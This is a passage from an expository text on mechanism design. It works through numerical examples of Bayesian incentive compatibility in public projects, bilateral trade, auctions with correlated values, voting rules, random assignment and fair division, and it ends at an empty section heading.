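Now suppose each farmer's value is either 2 or −1, with equal probability. If a farmer reports 2, the project always goes ahead, and the other farmer's value for it averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so the farmer who reported 2 is paid 0.5. If a farmer reports −1, the project goes ahead only when the other reports 2, which happens half the time, so the farmer who reported −1 is paid 2/2 = 1. Each farmer funds the other's payment.

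The table gives the results for a farmer whose true value is 2. It leaves out what this farmer pays the other farmer, which is the same for both reports.

| Report | If the other reports 2 | If the other reports −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 (false) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

Honesty is better by 0.5 on average. But if the farmer were sure the other would report 2, lying would gain 0.5, because the project would go ahead anyway and reporting −1 earns more. A farmer whose value is −1 does better by being honest in both cases. The mechanism is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible but not dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

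In this simple case, honesty is a dominant strategy even without the payments. With only two possible values, a farmer who wants the project can only lower its chances by reporting −1 instead of 2, and the reverse is true for a farmer who opposes it.

The payments become necessary when values can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. Without them, a farmer with a value of 0.5 would report 2 to make sure of the project, even though it might cost the other farmer 1. Suppose that values are uniformly distributed over this range. A report r between −1 and 1 leads to the project with probability (2 + r)/3 and earns an externality payment of (4 − r²)/6. A farmer whose value v is also between −1 and 1 therefore expects

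v(2 + r)/3 + (4 − r²)/6,

before paying the other farmer. This is highest at r = v. With a value of 0.5, the farmer expects about 1.04 from an honest report and 1 from a report of 2.

### When agents can refuse to take part

In the example with two values, each farmer expects to pay the other (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. This leaves a farmer with a value of 2 with 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75. A farmer with a value of −1 gets an unwanted project half the time, earns 1 for their report, and pays 0.75 on average:

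−0.5 + 1 − 0.75 = −0.25.

This farmer would rather have no mechanism and no project. The group can use these payments only if it can make farmers take part or if farmers commit before learning their own values. A farmer who doesn't yet know their value has an expected payoff of (1.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.75, so they are glad to join.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet point out in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* that a different set of balanced payments can sometimes solve the problem. Here, a farmer who reports 2 could pay 1 to the other farmer whenever the other reports −1. A farmer with a value of −1 then breaks even, because they receive 1 whenever they have to accept the project. A farmer with a value of 2 expects 1.5 from either report, so honesty does no worse than lying. These payments are the VCG charges from earlier, except that the money goes to the other farmer instead of being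 wasted. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, but it is still optimal on average over the other farmer's possible reports.

Voluntary participation is harder to achieve in large groups. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Mailath and Postlewaite's result that, if everyone must agree to a public project, the probability of funding it tends to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests this may help explain why French villages, where such decisions had to be unanimous, drained marshland and enclosed open fields much later than English villages.

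### Trade between two people

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the conflict with voluntary participation is unavoidable even with one seller and one buyer. The seller owns an object worth s to them, the buyer values it at b, and each knows only their own value. Efficiency requires them to trade whenever b is greater than s. If the values are independent and vary continuously over overlapping ranges, any Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that achieves this must either use outside money or leave some traders expecting to lose by taking part.

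The proof adds up how much the traders must receive. Suppose both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value b gets the object with probability b. This buyer could copy the report of a buyer whose value is lower by a small amount e. They would get the object with probability b − e and pay the same as that buyer, but the object would be worth e more to them. For them to report truthfully, their expected gain must be at least e(b − e) higher than the other buyer's. Adding up these small steps from 0 to b gives b²/2. If a buyer with value 0 doesn't lose, a buyer with value b must expect to gain at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

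Similarly, a seller with value s sells with probability 1 − s and must expect to gain at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together, the traders must receive 1/3 on average. But efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to provide the other 1/6.

VCG payments need the same subsidy. The buyer pays s and the seller receives b, so each gains b − s, the full value of the trade, and the outsider must cover the difference between the two payments. Relaxing dominance to Bayesian incentive compatibility doesn't reduce the average subsidy.

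The expected externality mechanism avoids the subsidy by making some traders worse off. If a fixed transfer splits the shortfall equally, a buyer expects to gain b²/2 − 1/12 and a seller expects to gain (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 would prefer not to take part.

The theorem can fail if there are gaps between the possible values, because traders can no longer pretend to have a value close to their true one. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. A fixed price of 2, which either trader can refuse, produces every worthwhile trade. The two-value version of the farmers' problem has a solution for the same reason. But if the farmers' values are uniform between −1 and 2, the method used for the buyer and seller shows that no balanced payments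 can keep everyone willing to take part. The efficient rule is worth about 1.15 to the farmers on average, and an outsider would have to add about 0.81.

### How much trade is still possible

Without a subsidy, the traders have to give up some worthwhile trades. Suppose they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least c. The traders must then receive (1 − c)³/3 between them, by the same calculation as before, and trade creates (1 − c)²(1 + 2c)/6. The gains from trade are large enough when

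2(1 − c) ≤ 1 + 2c,

or c ≥ 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that trading at a gap of 1/4 or more is the best that any mechanism can do in this case, with expected gains of 9/64.

A bargaining game studied earlier by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this maximum. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. Most traders name a price different from their true value. In the equivalent direct mechanism, they report their values honestly and trade at a price of (s + b + 0.5)/3 when b exceeds s by at least that much.

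The traders could also use a fixed price of 1/2 and trade only if both accept it. Both accept when the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average gain from these trades is 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8.

| Mechanism | When the traders trade | Expected gain | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy of 1/6 | b > s | 1/6 | 100% |
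| Best Bayesian mechanism without a subsidy | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s < 1/2 < b | 1/8 | 75% |

Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, make this comparison and argue that the Bayesian mechanism achieves a small improvement but is much more complex. Honesty is a dominant strategy with a fixed price, whereas the Bayesian mechanism requires each trader to have correct beliefs about the other, including about the other's beliefs. Kang and Vondrák also cite Hagerty and Rogerson's result that dominant-strategy mechanisms for bilateral trade with balanced budgets are essentially limited to fixed prices. In the uniform case, the weaker requirement therefore adds about 9 percent of the full gains from trade.

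Fixed prices can do worse under other distributions, but Kang and Vondrák prove that if both values come from the same distribution, setting the price at that distribution's mean achieves at least half of the full gains from trade. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, gives the same guarantee when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several studies in which trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Two people can also trade efficiently if their expected gains from trade are large enough and an outsider can absorb imbalances in the budget.

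### Side bets on correlated values

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the traders' values are independent. Without this assumption, the results can be very different. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that when bidders' values are correlated, a seller can often earn as much on average as if she knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

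Suppose two bidders each value an item at either 10 or 25. The two values are equally likely, and there is an 80 percent chance that both bidders have the same value. The seller holds a second-price auction and breaks ties with a coin toss. A bidder with a value of 10 never gains anything. A bidder with a value of 25 gains 15 if the other's value is 10, and so expects to gain 0.2 × 15 = 3. The seller earns 16 on average, while the item is worth 19 on average to the bidder who values it most.

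To collect the missing 3, the seller requires each bidder to accept a side bet before entering the auction. The bidder pays her 4 if the other bidder reports 25, and receives 1 from her if the other reports 10. The expected cost of this bet depends on the bidder's own value:

- With a value of 10, it is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.
- With a value of 25, it is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.

On average, the bet costs nothing to bidders who expected no gain from the auction and costs 3 to those who expected to gain 3. Both types are therefore just willing to enter, and the seller now earns the full 19.

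Honesty is still a dominant strategy, because bidders' own reports can't change the terms of their bets. Averaging matters for the decision to enter. A bidder with a value of 10 will lose 4 if the other bidder reports 25, and accepts this risk only because the bet breaks even on average.

With more types, the seller can offer a separate bet for each possible report. On average, the bet breaks even for an agent who reports truthfully and loses money for one who lies, and the seller can raise the stakes until no lie is worthwhile. This works if no type's beliefs about the other agents are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Making truthful reporting a dominant strategy requires a somewhat stronger condition.

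Even a very weak correlation can be enough, but the bets become very large. If the two bidders in the example have the same value with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, a bidder who takes the bet pays about 187 if the other reports 25 and receives about 180 if the other reports 10, although the item is worth at most 25. If the values are independent, both types have the same beliefs about the other bidder, so no bet can distinguish them.

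### Why economists distrust the result

In this model, bidders benefit from their private information when values are independent, but the slightest correlation makes it worthless. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, quote McAfee and Reny's remark that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". The usual conclusion is that the model leaves out something that protects bidders in practice.

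One possibility is that bidders can't or won't accept the bets. Amarante's *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (2002) cites work by Robert showing that full extraction fails if bidders are risk averse or if there is a limit on how much they can lose. In the bet of 187 against 180, a bidder might not have 187 to pay, and one who did would probably want compensation for the risk.

The seller also has to know exactly how beliefs vary with values. Hellwig calls such mechanisms "highly nonrobust". In theory, though, they can often solve the participation problem for public projects too. When values are correlated, side bets can make people willing to join an efficient mechanism whose budget balances on average. Hellwig leaves open whether the budget can also balance in every case.

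Heifetz and Neeman question a different assumption, that an agent's beliefs reveal their preferences. In the auction example, a bidder who thinks the other probably has a value of 10 must have a value of 10 too. If some bidders with a value of 25 also think there is an 80 percent chance that the other's value is 10, any bet has the same expected cost for them as for bidders with a value of 10. If the seller then makes the auction attractive enough for the lower-value bidders to enter, the higher-value bidders can report 10 and gain 15 more than a lower-value bidder would whenever they win, so the seller can no longer collect the full value of the item.

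How common this obstacle is depends on which priors the seller considers possible. If the number of types is fixed in advance, Crémer and McLean's method works for almost all priors. Heifetz and Neeman instead allow any finite number of types. They show that if beliefs reveal preferences under one prior but not under another, they don't reveal preferences under any mixture of the two. In this setting, full extraction is possible only for a negligible set of priors. In Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), the designer knows only a set of beliefs that each type might have, and must use a mechanism that works for all of them. Full extraction is then neither typically possible nor typically impossible.

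## Voting and dividing goods without money

Most of the mechanisms so far charge agents who change the outcome in their own favour. Elections have no such payments, and neither do most school admissions systems or divisions of an inheritance. Without payments, the designer can reward honesty only through the outcome, and very few rules make honesty a dominant strategy.

### Dictators and drawn ballots

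The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that use voters' rankings to choose one option without using chance. If more than two options can win, either one voter always gets their favourite of the possible outcomes, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. The theorem assumes voters may hold any ranking. If the options lie on a line, such as tax rates, and each voter likes options less the further they are from their favourite, the group can choose the median favourite and no voter can gain by misreporting.

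Lotteries help less here than in auctions. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that use voters' rankings to set each option's probability of being chosen. He called such a rule strategy-proof if honesty maximises a voter's expected utility whatever the others report and however strongly the voter feels about each option. This definition requires truthfulness in expectation for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking.

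One strategy-proof rule picks a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another picks two options at random and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority vote. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a mixture of rules in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win.

Suppose the rule must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option. With three or more options, this leaves only random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the one whose first choice wins. Random dictatorship can't choose a compromise that nobody ranks first. If one voter values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1, a fair draw gives each an expected utility of 0.5, although B would give both of them 0.9. Gibbard showed that the only strategy-proof rule that always avoids such losses is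 an ordinary dictatorship.

### A vote that might break a tie

These theorems require honesty to be optimal even for a voter who knows how everyone else will vote. Real voters usually don't know how the group ranks the options, and this uncertainty can make honesty their best strategy.

Suppose a voter values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, and the option with the most votes wins. The voter's ballot matters only if it breaks a tie between two leading options. If they vote for the third option instead, a coin toss settles the tie.

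| Tie between | Vote for A (honest) | Vote for B | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average if equally likely | 0.767 | 0.567 | 0.2 |

A voter who knew that B and C were tied would vote for B. But if all three ties are equally likely, voting for A is better on average. Now let q be the probability that the tie is between B and C, and suppose the other two ties are equally likely. The average gain from honesty is

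0.45(1 − q) − 0.3q = 0.45 − 0.75q,

so lying pays only if q is above 0.6. A voter needs to be fairly sure that A is out of the running, which is the kind of thing an opinion poll can tell them.

The threshold depends on how much the voter likes B. If B is worth v instead of 0.6, the voter does better by voting honestly as long as v is less than 1.5(1 − q). When q is 1/3, this holds for every v below 1. When q is higher, voters who like B almost as much as A do better by voting for B.

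### Honesty at every strength of preference

A rule that collects only rankings cannot depend on any other information about voters' utility functions. For such rules, d'Aspremont and Peleg introduced ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility (OBIC) in *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees* (1988). A rule is OBIC if honesty is optimal on average over the others' ballots for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Equivalently, for every number k, an honest ranking gives the voter at least as high a chance of getting one of their top k options as any false ranking. As with other forms of honesty on average, OBIC is weaker than strategy-proofness only if the designer can rule out some beliefs.

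In the tie example, the designer has to rule out almost all beliefs about how likely each tie is. A voter who ranks the options A, B, C and likes B almost as much as A will be honest only if a tie between A and C is at least as likely as one between B and C. A voter who ranks them B, A, C and likes A almost as much as B will be honest only if a tie between B and C is at least as likely as one between A and C. If voters share the same beliefs, both will be honest only if those two ties are equally likely. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so all three ties must be equally likely.

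Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, showed that many rules are OBIC under uniform beliefs, which treat voters' rankings as independent and every ranking as equally likely. Mishra (2014) explains in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms* that a rule is OBIC under these beliefs if it treats all options alike and the winner still wins when a voter moves it up one place. But Majumdar and Sen also showed that under generic independent beliefs, with at least three options, dictatorship is the only OBIC rule that always elects an option that every voter ranks first. Beliefs are generic if no two different sets of ballot combinations from the other voters have exactly the same probability. Almost all independent beliefs are generic (the exceptions have measure zero).

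The result sounds worse for honest voting than it is, because a rule fails OBIC even if the only voters with a reason to lie are nearly indifferent. In the tie example, raising q from 1/3 to 0.34 violates OBIC, but only voters who value B at more than 0.99 then have a reason to lie, and they gain almost nothing from it.

OBIC can also admit strange rules, including some under which an option can lose because it gained votes. In an example from Mishra, three voters choose between two options. A unanimous choice wins, but otherwise the option with fewer votes wins. Suppose two of the voters each independently favour A with probability 0.3. They agree 58 percent of the time, and the third voter then gets whichever option they vote for. When the two disagree, the third voter gets the option they voted against. That voter therefore gets their favourite 58 percent of the time by voting honestly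 and only 42 percent of the time by lying. Mishra proves that, under generic independent beliefs, an OBIC rule is strategy-proof if it keeps choosing the winner when that option moves up a place in a voter's ranking. This holds even when the options lie on a line.

More voting rules are ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC) when voters' beliefs are positively correlated or when the rules can use lotteries. Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen showed in 2015 that if voters expect others to agree with them, some rules that are far from dictatorial stay OBIC when beliefs change slightly. Bose and Roy (2022), in *Correction to “Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs”*, found a counterexample to that paper's necessary condition for such rules and replaced the condition. For two voters, *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* shows that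 a rule using lotteries can be OBIC under a generic independent belief without being a random dictatorship, even if it treats the voters alike and never chooses an option that both rank below another.

### Checking a few ballots

A designer may not know which belief voters hold, but may assume that each voter sees the other ballots as independent draws from one distribution. McLennan proved in 2011 that if honesty must be optimal under all such beliefs, random dictatorship is again the only rule that treats voters alike and never chooses an option that everyone ranks below another. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) shows that relaxing the efficiency condition slightly helps little, because any rule that approximately satisfies even a very weak form of unanimity must still be close to random dictatorship.

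Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, avoid this result by assuming that voters think a near-tie is very unlikely. Their method can be added to almost any voting rule. With probability 1 − q, the usual rule decides the election. With probability q, the mechanism draws one voter and two options at random and adopts the one that voter ranked higher. A voter who misreported their order gets the option they like less.

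If there are N voters, each has a q/N chance of being the one drawn. With a million voters and q at 1 percent, that is one in 100 million. Honesty is optimal for a voter who thinks their chance of changing the result under the usual rule is even smaller, after allowing for how much they care about each pair of options. Núñez and Pivato show that if the perceived chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/N as the electorate grows, the designer can let q shrink to zero while almost every voter still does best by being honest. The chance falls this fast if voters expect a winning margin that grows in proportion to the electorate. It doesn't if they consider every ranking equally likely, a belief that helps ordinary rules to be OBIC, because near-ties are then too common.

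### Why efficient rules invite exaggeration

Rankings alone can't show whether a compromise is worth making, so a designer might ask voters for their utilities and choose the option with the highest total. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, proved that this rule doesn't always make truthful reporting a voter's best choice, even in expectation. In their model, any number of voters assign each option a utility between 0 and 1. These utilities may be correlated, but they must have a joint probability density and every combination must be possible. A rule is ex ante efficient if, before anyone learns their own preferences, no other rule would raise some voter's expected utility without lowering another's. The only rules that are both ex ante efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible are dictatorships.

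The proof has two steps. First, an ex ante efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of the voters' utilities, because a designer who can use lotteries can blend any two rules, which makes the set of achievable expected utilities convex.

Second, unless one voter has all the weight, some voter has a positive weight of no more than half. This voter can report 1 for their favourite option, 0 for their least favourite, and their true utilities for the rest. Raising the favourite's score can only make it win, and lowering the worst option's score can only make it lose, so the exaggeration never hurts the voter. It also has a positive probability of helping, because the others have enough weight to outvote an honest report and any combination of their utilities is possible.

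Suppose two voters have equal weight and all utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A voter who values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 gets A with probability 0.68 by reporting honestly, for an expected utility of 0.536. By reporting 1 and 0, they get A for certain and a utility of 0.6. Uncertainty about the other voter doesn't discourage this lie, because exaggerating a preference for A under an efficient rule can't prevent A from winning, whereas the false vote for B in the tie example could.

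The theorem rules out full efficiency, but a voting rule may still take some account of how strongly voters care. Kikuchi and Koriyama note Jackson and Sonnenschein's result that a group facing many independent copies of the same decision can come close to efficiency by linking them. Linking prevents a voter from claiming to care intensely about every decision.

### What honest ballots can reveal about intensity

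When there are only two options, it is hard for a voting rule to take account of how strongly voters care. Everyone who favours A wants the highest possible chance of A, so mild and keen supporters would all choose whichever ballot improved that chance most. Azrieli and Kim showed in 2014 that, when voters' types are independent, the best Bayesian incentive compatible rules are weighted majority rules, which ignore reported intensities. These rules may still give more weight to voters who are known to have more at stake.

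An anonymous rule can't assign weights like this. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) proves that, with two voters, even rules that use reports of how strongly voters feel can't improve on majority rules. With three or more voters, they sometimes can, because the rule can use the reports to give more influence to voters with higher average stakes while treating identical ballots the same.

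With three options, a vote can reveal how much a voter values their middle option relative to the other two. Suppose a voter values options A, B and C at 1, v and 0, where v is between 0 and 1. One ballot moves 10 percentage points of probability from C to A, and another moves 15 points from C to B. The voter gains 0.1 from the first ballot and 0.15v from the second, so they choose the second only if v is above 2/3. Their choice therefore gives information about v that their ranking would not. Semin Kim proves that, if the options are symmetric in advance and so are the voters, some incentive compatible rule that uses intensities achieves higher welfare than any rule based on rankings.

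In *Fully sincere voting*, Wolitzky (2009) instead changes what counts as an honest ballot. A rule is fully sincere if two conditions hold whatever the other votes are. First, voters gain by voting for an option exactly when they prefer it to what would happen without that vote. Second, they never gain by voting for a less-preferred option instead of a more-preferred one.

Choosing each option with probability equal to its share of the votes meets both conditions. If V votes have been cast and the resulting lottery is worth L to a voter, an extra vote for an option worth u changes this to

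(VL + u)/(V + 1),

which is higher than L exactly when u is higher than L. Take the voter with values of 1, 0.6 and 0, who may vote for as many options as they like. If the others have cast two votes for A, two for B and six for C, the lottery is worth 0.32. Voting for A raises this to about 0.38, and also voting for B raises it to 0.40. If A has the six votes and C has two, the lottery is worth 0.72, and the voter should vote only for A.

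Wolitzky proves that if only the vote totals matter, every fully sincere rule is a blend of the vote-share lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, and a fixed lottery that ignores the votes. No deterministic rule is fully sincere. The ballots contain information about how strongly voters prefer each option, but the vote-share lottery uses it poorly, since an option with a sixth of the votes still wins a sixth of the time. A voter who can support several options also has no dominant strategy, because whether to vote for option B depends on how the others have voted. If everyone has one vote, the vote-share lottery is random dictatorship.

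### Assigning one object to each person

Assigning schools, student rooms and teaching posts raises a similar problem, except that each agent cares only about what they receive. Zhou proved in 1990 that no assignment mechanism, even with lotteries, can be strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric between agents.

*Partial Strategyproofness* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) measures how close a mechanism comes to strategy-proofness. Its main example is the Probabilistic Serial mechanism, in which agents collect shares of objects, and each share is a probability of receiving the object. All agents collect shares at the same speed, starting with their favourite object and moving to the next one on their list when its shares run out.

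Suppose agent 1 ranks three objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. Eating a whole object alone takes one unit of time. Agents 2 and 3 finish b at time 1/2, when agent 1 has eaten half of a. Agent 2 then joins agent 1, and they finish a at time 3/4. All three agents spend the remaining time on c. If agent 1 claims to prefer b to a, all three start on b and finish it at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 then share a until time 5/6.

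| Agent 1's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, a, c (false) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If c is worth nothing to agent 1, the agent loses a quarter of the value of a by lying and gains a third of the value of b. Honesty is therefore at least as good as lying if b is worth no more than 3/4 as much as a. If a is worth 1 and b is worth 0.6, honesty gives 0.75 and lying gives 0.7. If b is worth 0.9 instead, honesty still gives 0.75 but lying gives 0.8.

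A mechanism is r-partially strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent who values each object at no more than r times the next better one, with values measured relative to their worst object. When r = 1, the mechanism is fully strategyproof. Mennle and Seuken show that for the Probabilistic Serial mechanism with three agents and three objects, the largest such r is 3/4. Agents whose values for different objects are far enough apart can therefore be honest without forming beliefs about the others. The remaining agents might gain by lying, but only by a limited amount.

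Mennle and Seuken also identify which part of strategy-proofness the mechanism gives up. When an agent swaps two neighbouring objects on their list, a strategy-proof mechanism must satisfy three conditions:

- If the agent's chances change at all, the object they moved up becomes more likely.
- Their chances of getting anything they rank above the pair stay the same.
- Their chances of getting anything they rank below the pair stay the same.

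The first two conditions are enough for partial strategyproofness at some r above 0. In the example, the last condition fails because agent 1's lie reduces their chance of getting c from 1/4 to 1/6.

Partial strategyproofness can distinguish between mechanisms that cities use to assign school places. In the classical Boston mechanism, a student whose first choice rejects them applies to their second choice in the second round, even if that school is already full. In an adaptive version, they apply instead to their favorite school that still has places. With random priorities, only the adaptive version is partially strategyproof.

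Agents in the Probabilistic Serial mechanism can also have an incentive to report truthfully when they average over the other agents' reports, but, as in voting, small changes in beliefs can remove it. Dasgupta and Mishra (2020), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, prove that the mechanism is OBIC under uniform beliefs. They also prove that, with at least four agents, no mechanism can remain OBIC under slight changes to the common distribution of preferences while also being ordinally efficient and treating agents with identical preferences equally. Ordinal efficiency means that no other assignment would improve every agent's chances of getting their higher-ranked objects.

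### Fair lotteries over bundles

When agents can receive several items, a common aim is to avoid envy. An allocation is envy-free up to one item if nobody would prefer another agent's bundle after some item was removed from it. Such an allocation can always be found if agents are honest and the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values. But no deterministic mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy can guarantee one, even for two agents. Such a mechanism can't even guarantee that adding and removing some fixed number of items would eliminate envy.

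Bu and Tao (2024) show in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* that truthfulness in expectation allows much fairer results. For two agents, their mechanism gives each item to each agent with probability 1/2, and every allocation it might produce is envy-free up to one item.

A small example shows how a lottery can do this. Suppose Ann values items W, X, Y and Z at 10, 6, 3 and 1, and Bob values them at 8, 4, 7 and 1. Pairing the items in order of Ann's values puts W with X and Y with Z, and pairing them in order of Bob's puts W with Y and X with Z. Splitting every pair gives the bundles {W, Z} and {X, Y}, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Ann values these bundles at 11 and 9. If she gets {X, Y}, she does not envy Bob once W is removed from his bundle. Likewise, if Bob gets {W, Z}, he does not envy Ann once Y is removed from hers. Splitting the pairs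 works in general because the item an agent gets from each of their own pairs is worth at least as much to them as either item in the next pair.

Ann gets each item half the time whatever she reports, so her expected value is always 10 and lying can't raise it. But if she knew the coin would give her the bundle with W, she could report the order W, Z, X, Y. The bundles would then be {W, X} and {Y, Z}, and she would get a bundle worth 16 instead of 11.

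With three agents, giving everyone an equal chance of each item can be incompatible with envy-freeness up to one item. Bu and Tao find another truthful-in-expectation lottery in which no agent would envy another after adding one item to their own bundle and removing one from the other's. For n agents, adding (n − 1)² items and removing n − 1 is enough to eliminate envy, however many items there are.

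These lotteries barely respond to what agents want. If Ann cares only about W and Bob only about X, giving each of them an equal chance of each item wastes half the possible value on average. Bu and Tao can also guarantee that no other allocation would make one agent better off without making another worse off, but only if agents' values for items are limited to two possible numbers. With three possible numbers, no method can combine truthfulness in expectation, this form of efficiency and a fixed limit on envy, even for two agents.

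### What averaging adds when values are random

Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, compare dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility. They assume that every agent's value for every item is an independent draw from the same distribution, and they judge mechanisms by average welfare instead of the worst case.

| Requirement | Agents | Share of the best average welfare |
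|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy | 2 | (2 + √2)/4, or about 85.4% |
| Dominant-strategy | any number | about 74.5% |
| Dominant-strategy, with no envy in almost all cases | any number | 50% |
| Bayesian, with no envy in almost all cases | any number | 1 − ε, for any ε above 0 |

The figures are guarantees for large numbers of items. The 85.4 percent guarantee for two agents is the best possible, since Halpern and colleagues find a distribution for which no dominant-strategy mechanism does better. They also show that in this case a designer who knows the distribution can avoid envy almost always without lowering the guarantee.

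In the distribution that sets this limit, an item is worth 1 to an agent with probability 0.586, very rarely worth a huge amount, and otherwise worth nothing. The rare huge values add 0.414 to an item's average value, bringing it to 1. The best allocation gives each item to whoever values it more, for an average of about 1.657 per item.

One type of dominant-strategy mechanism lets one agent pick a fixed number of items and gives the other agent the rest. If that number is just large enough for the first agent to take everything they value, they get an average of 1 per item across all items. The other agent gets the remaining 41.4 percent of items, worth 1 each on average, which adds 0.414 for a total of 1.414. If the number covers only the first agent's jackpots, they get 0.414 and the other agent gets about 1, for the same total. In both cases, the first agent picks without knowing which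 items the other values highly, and the mechanism achieves 1.414/1.657, or 85.4 percent of the best welfare. Halpern and colleagues prove that the only other building block, swapping two fixed bundles if both agents agree, does no better.

Bayesian mechanisms can compare the agents' reports item by item. For example, suppose two agents each rank all the items, and each item goes to whoever ranks it higher, with a coin toss for ties. Since all values come from the same distribution, each agent considers every ranking by the other equally likely. An agent's chance of winning an item therefore depends only on where they rank it. With three items, the chance is 5/6 for the item ranked first, 1/2 for the second and 1/6 for the third. Honesty is optimal on average because it gives the best chances to the items the agent values most. When there are many items, an item's rank also predicts its value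 well, so nearly every item goes to the agent who values it more.

Truthful reporting isn't a dominant strategy under this rule. Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z at 10, 9 and 8 and knows that the other agent ranks them in the same order. If the agent reports truthfully, a coin toss decides each item, and the agent gets 13.5 on average. If the agent instead reports Y, Z, X, they win Y and Z, worth 17 in total. An agent who only expects the other to share their tastes could also gain by misreporting. The assumption of independent draws rules this out because it implies that no item is more likely to be popular than another.

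Halpern and colleagues allow each agent's values to come from a different distribution. The designer must then know the distributions, and the guarantee becomes approximate Pareto efficiency instead of nearly maximal welfare. For correlated values, they cite a lottery by Garg and colleagues that is truthful in expectation and avoids envy in almost all cases.

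## A shared quality that no agent has private information about

Agents may be unsure how good the options are, as well as what other agents will report. If nobody has private information about the options' quality, nobody can lie about it, and the uncertainty often has no effect on incentives. It does affect them if the mechanism reacts to the quality as it becomes known, or if agents disagree about the odds and have to report their beliefs to the mechanism.

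### When expected values are enough

Ann and Bob are bidding for a plot of land in a second-price auction. The land alone is worth 6 to Ann and 4 to Bob, and groundwater would add 10 for either of them. Nobody has drilled yet, and both think there is a 30 percent chance of water. If they are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, the plot is worth 9 to Ann and 7 to Bob. Ann's average gain from winning at price p is 9 − p, the same as if the plot were certain to be worth 9, so bidding 9 is optimal for her whatever Bob bids.

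Ann and Bob don't have to agree about the chance of water, since each opinion affects only that person's own bid. Ann also learns nothing about the water from winning, whereas if Bob had private test results, she would have to worry that she won because his results were bad (the winner's curse). *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to customers of a cloud computing service. Customers can't predict or control traffic and machine failures, so it makes sense for them to bid their expected reward.

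Ann may still regret her bid. She wins and pays 7, which gains her 9 if there is water but loses her 1 if there isn't. The seller can remove this regret by setting the price after someone has drilled. Bidders report what the land is worth to them without water, and the winner pays the other bidder's report, plus 10 if there is water. Ann then pays 4 or 14 and gains 2 either way, so honesty is optimal whether or not there is water.

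Charging advertisers per click has a similar effect. The bill rises and falls with the number of clicks, so an advertiser only has to know what a click is worth. This becomes harder when the mechanism also uses the clicks to decide which ads to show.

### A price that depends on clicks nobody saw

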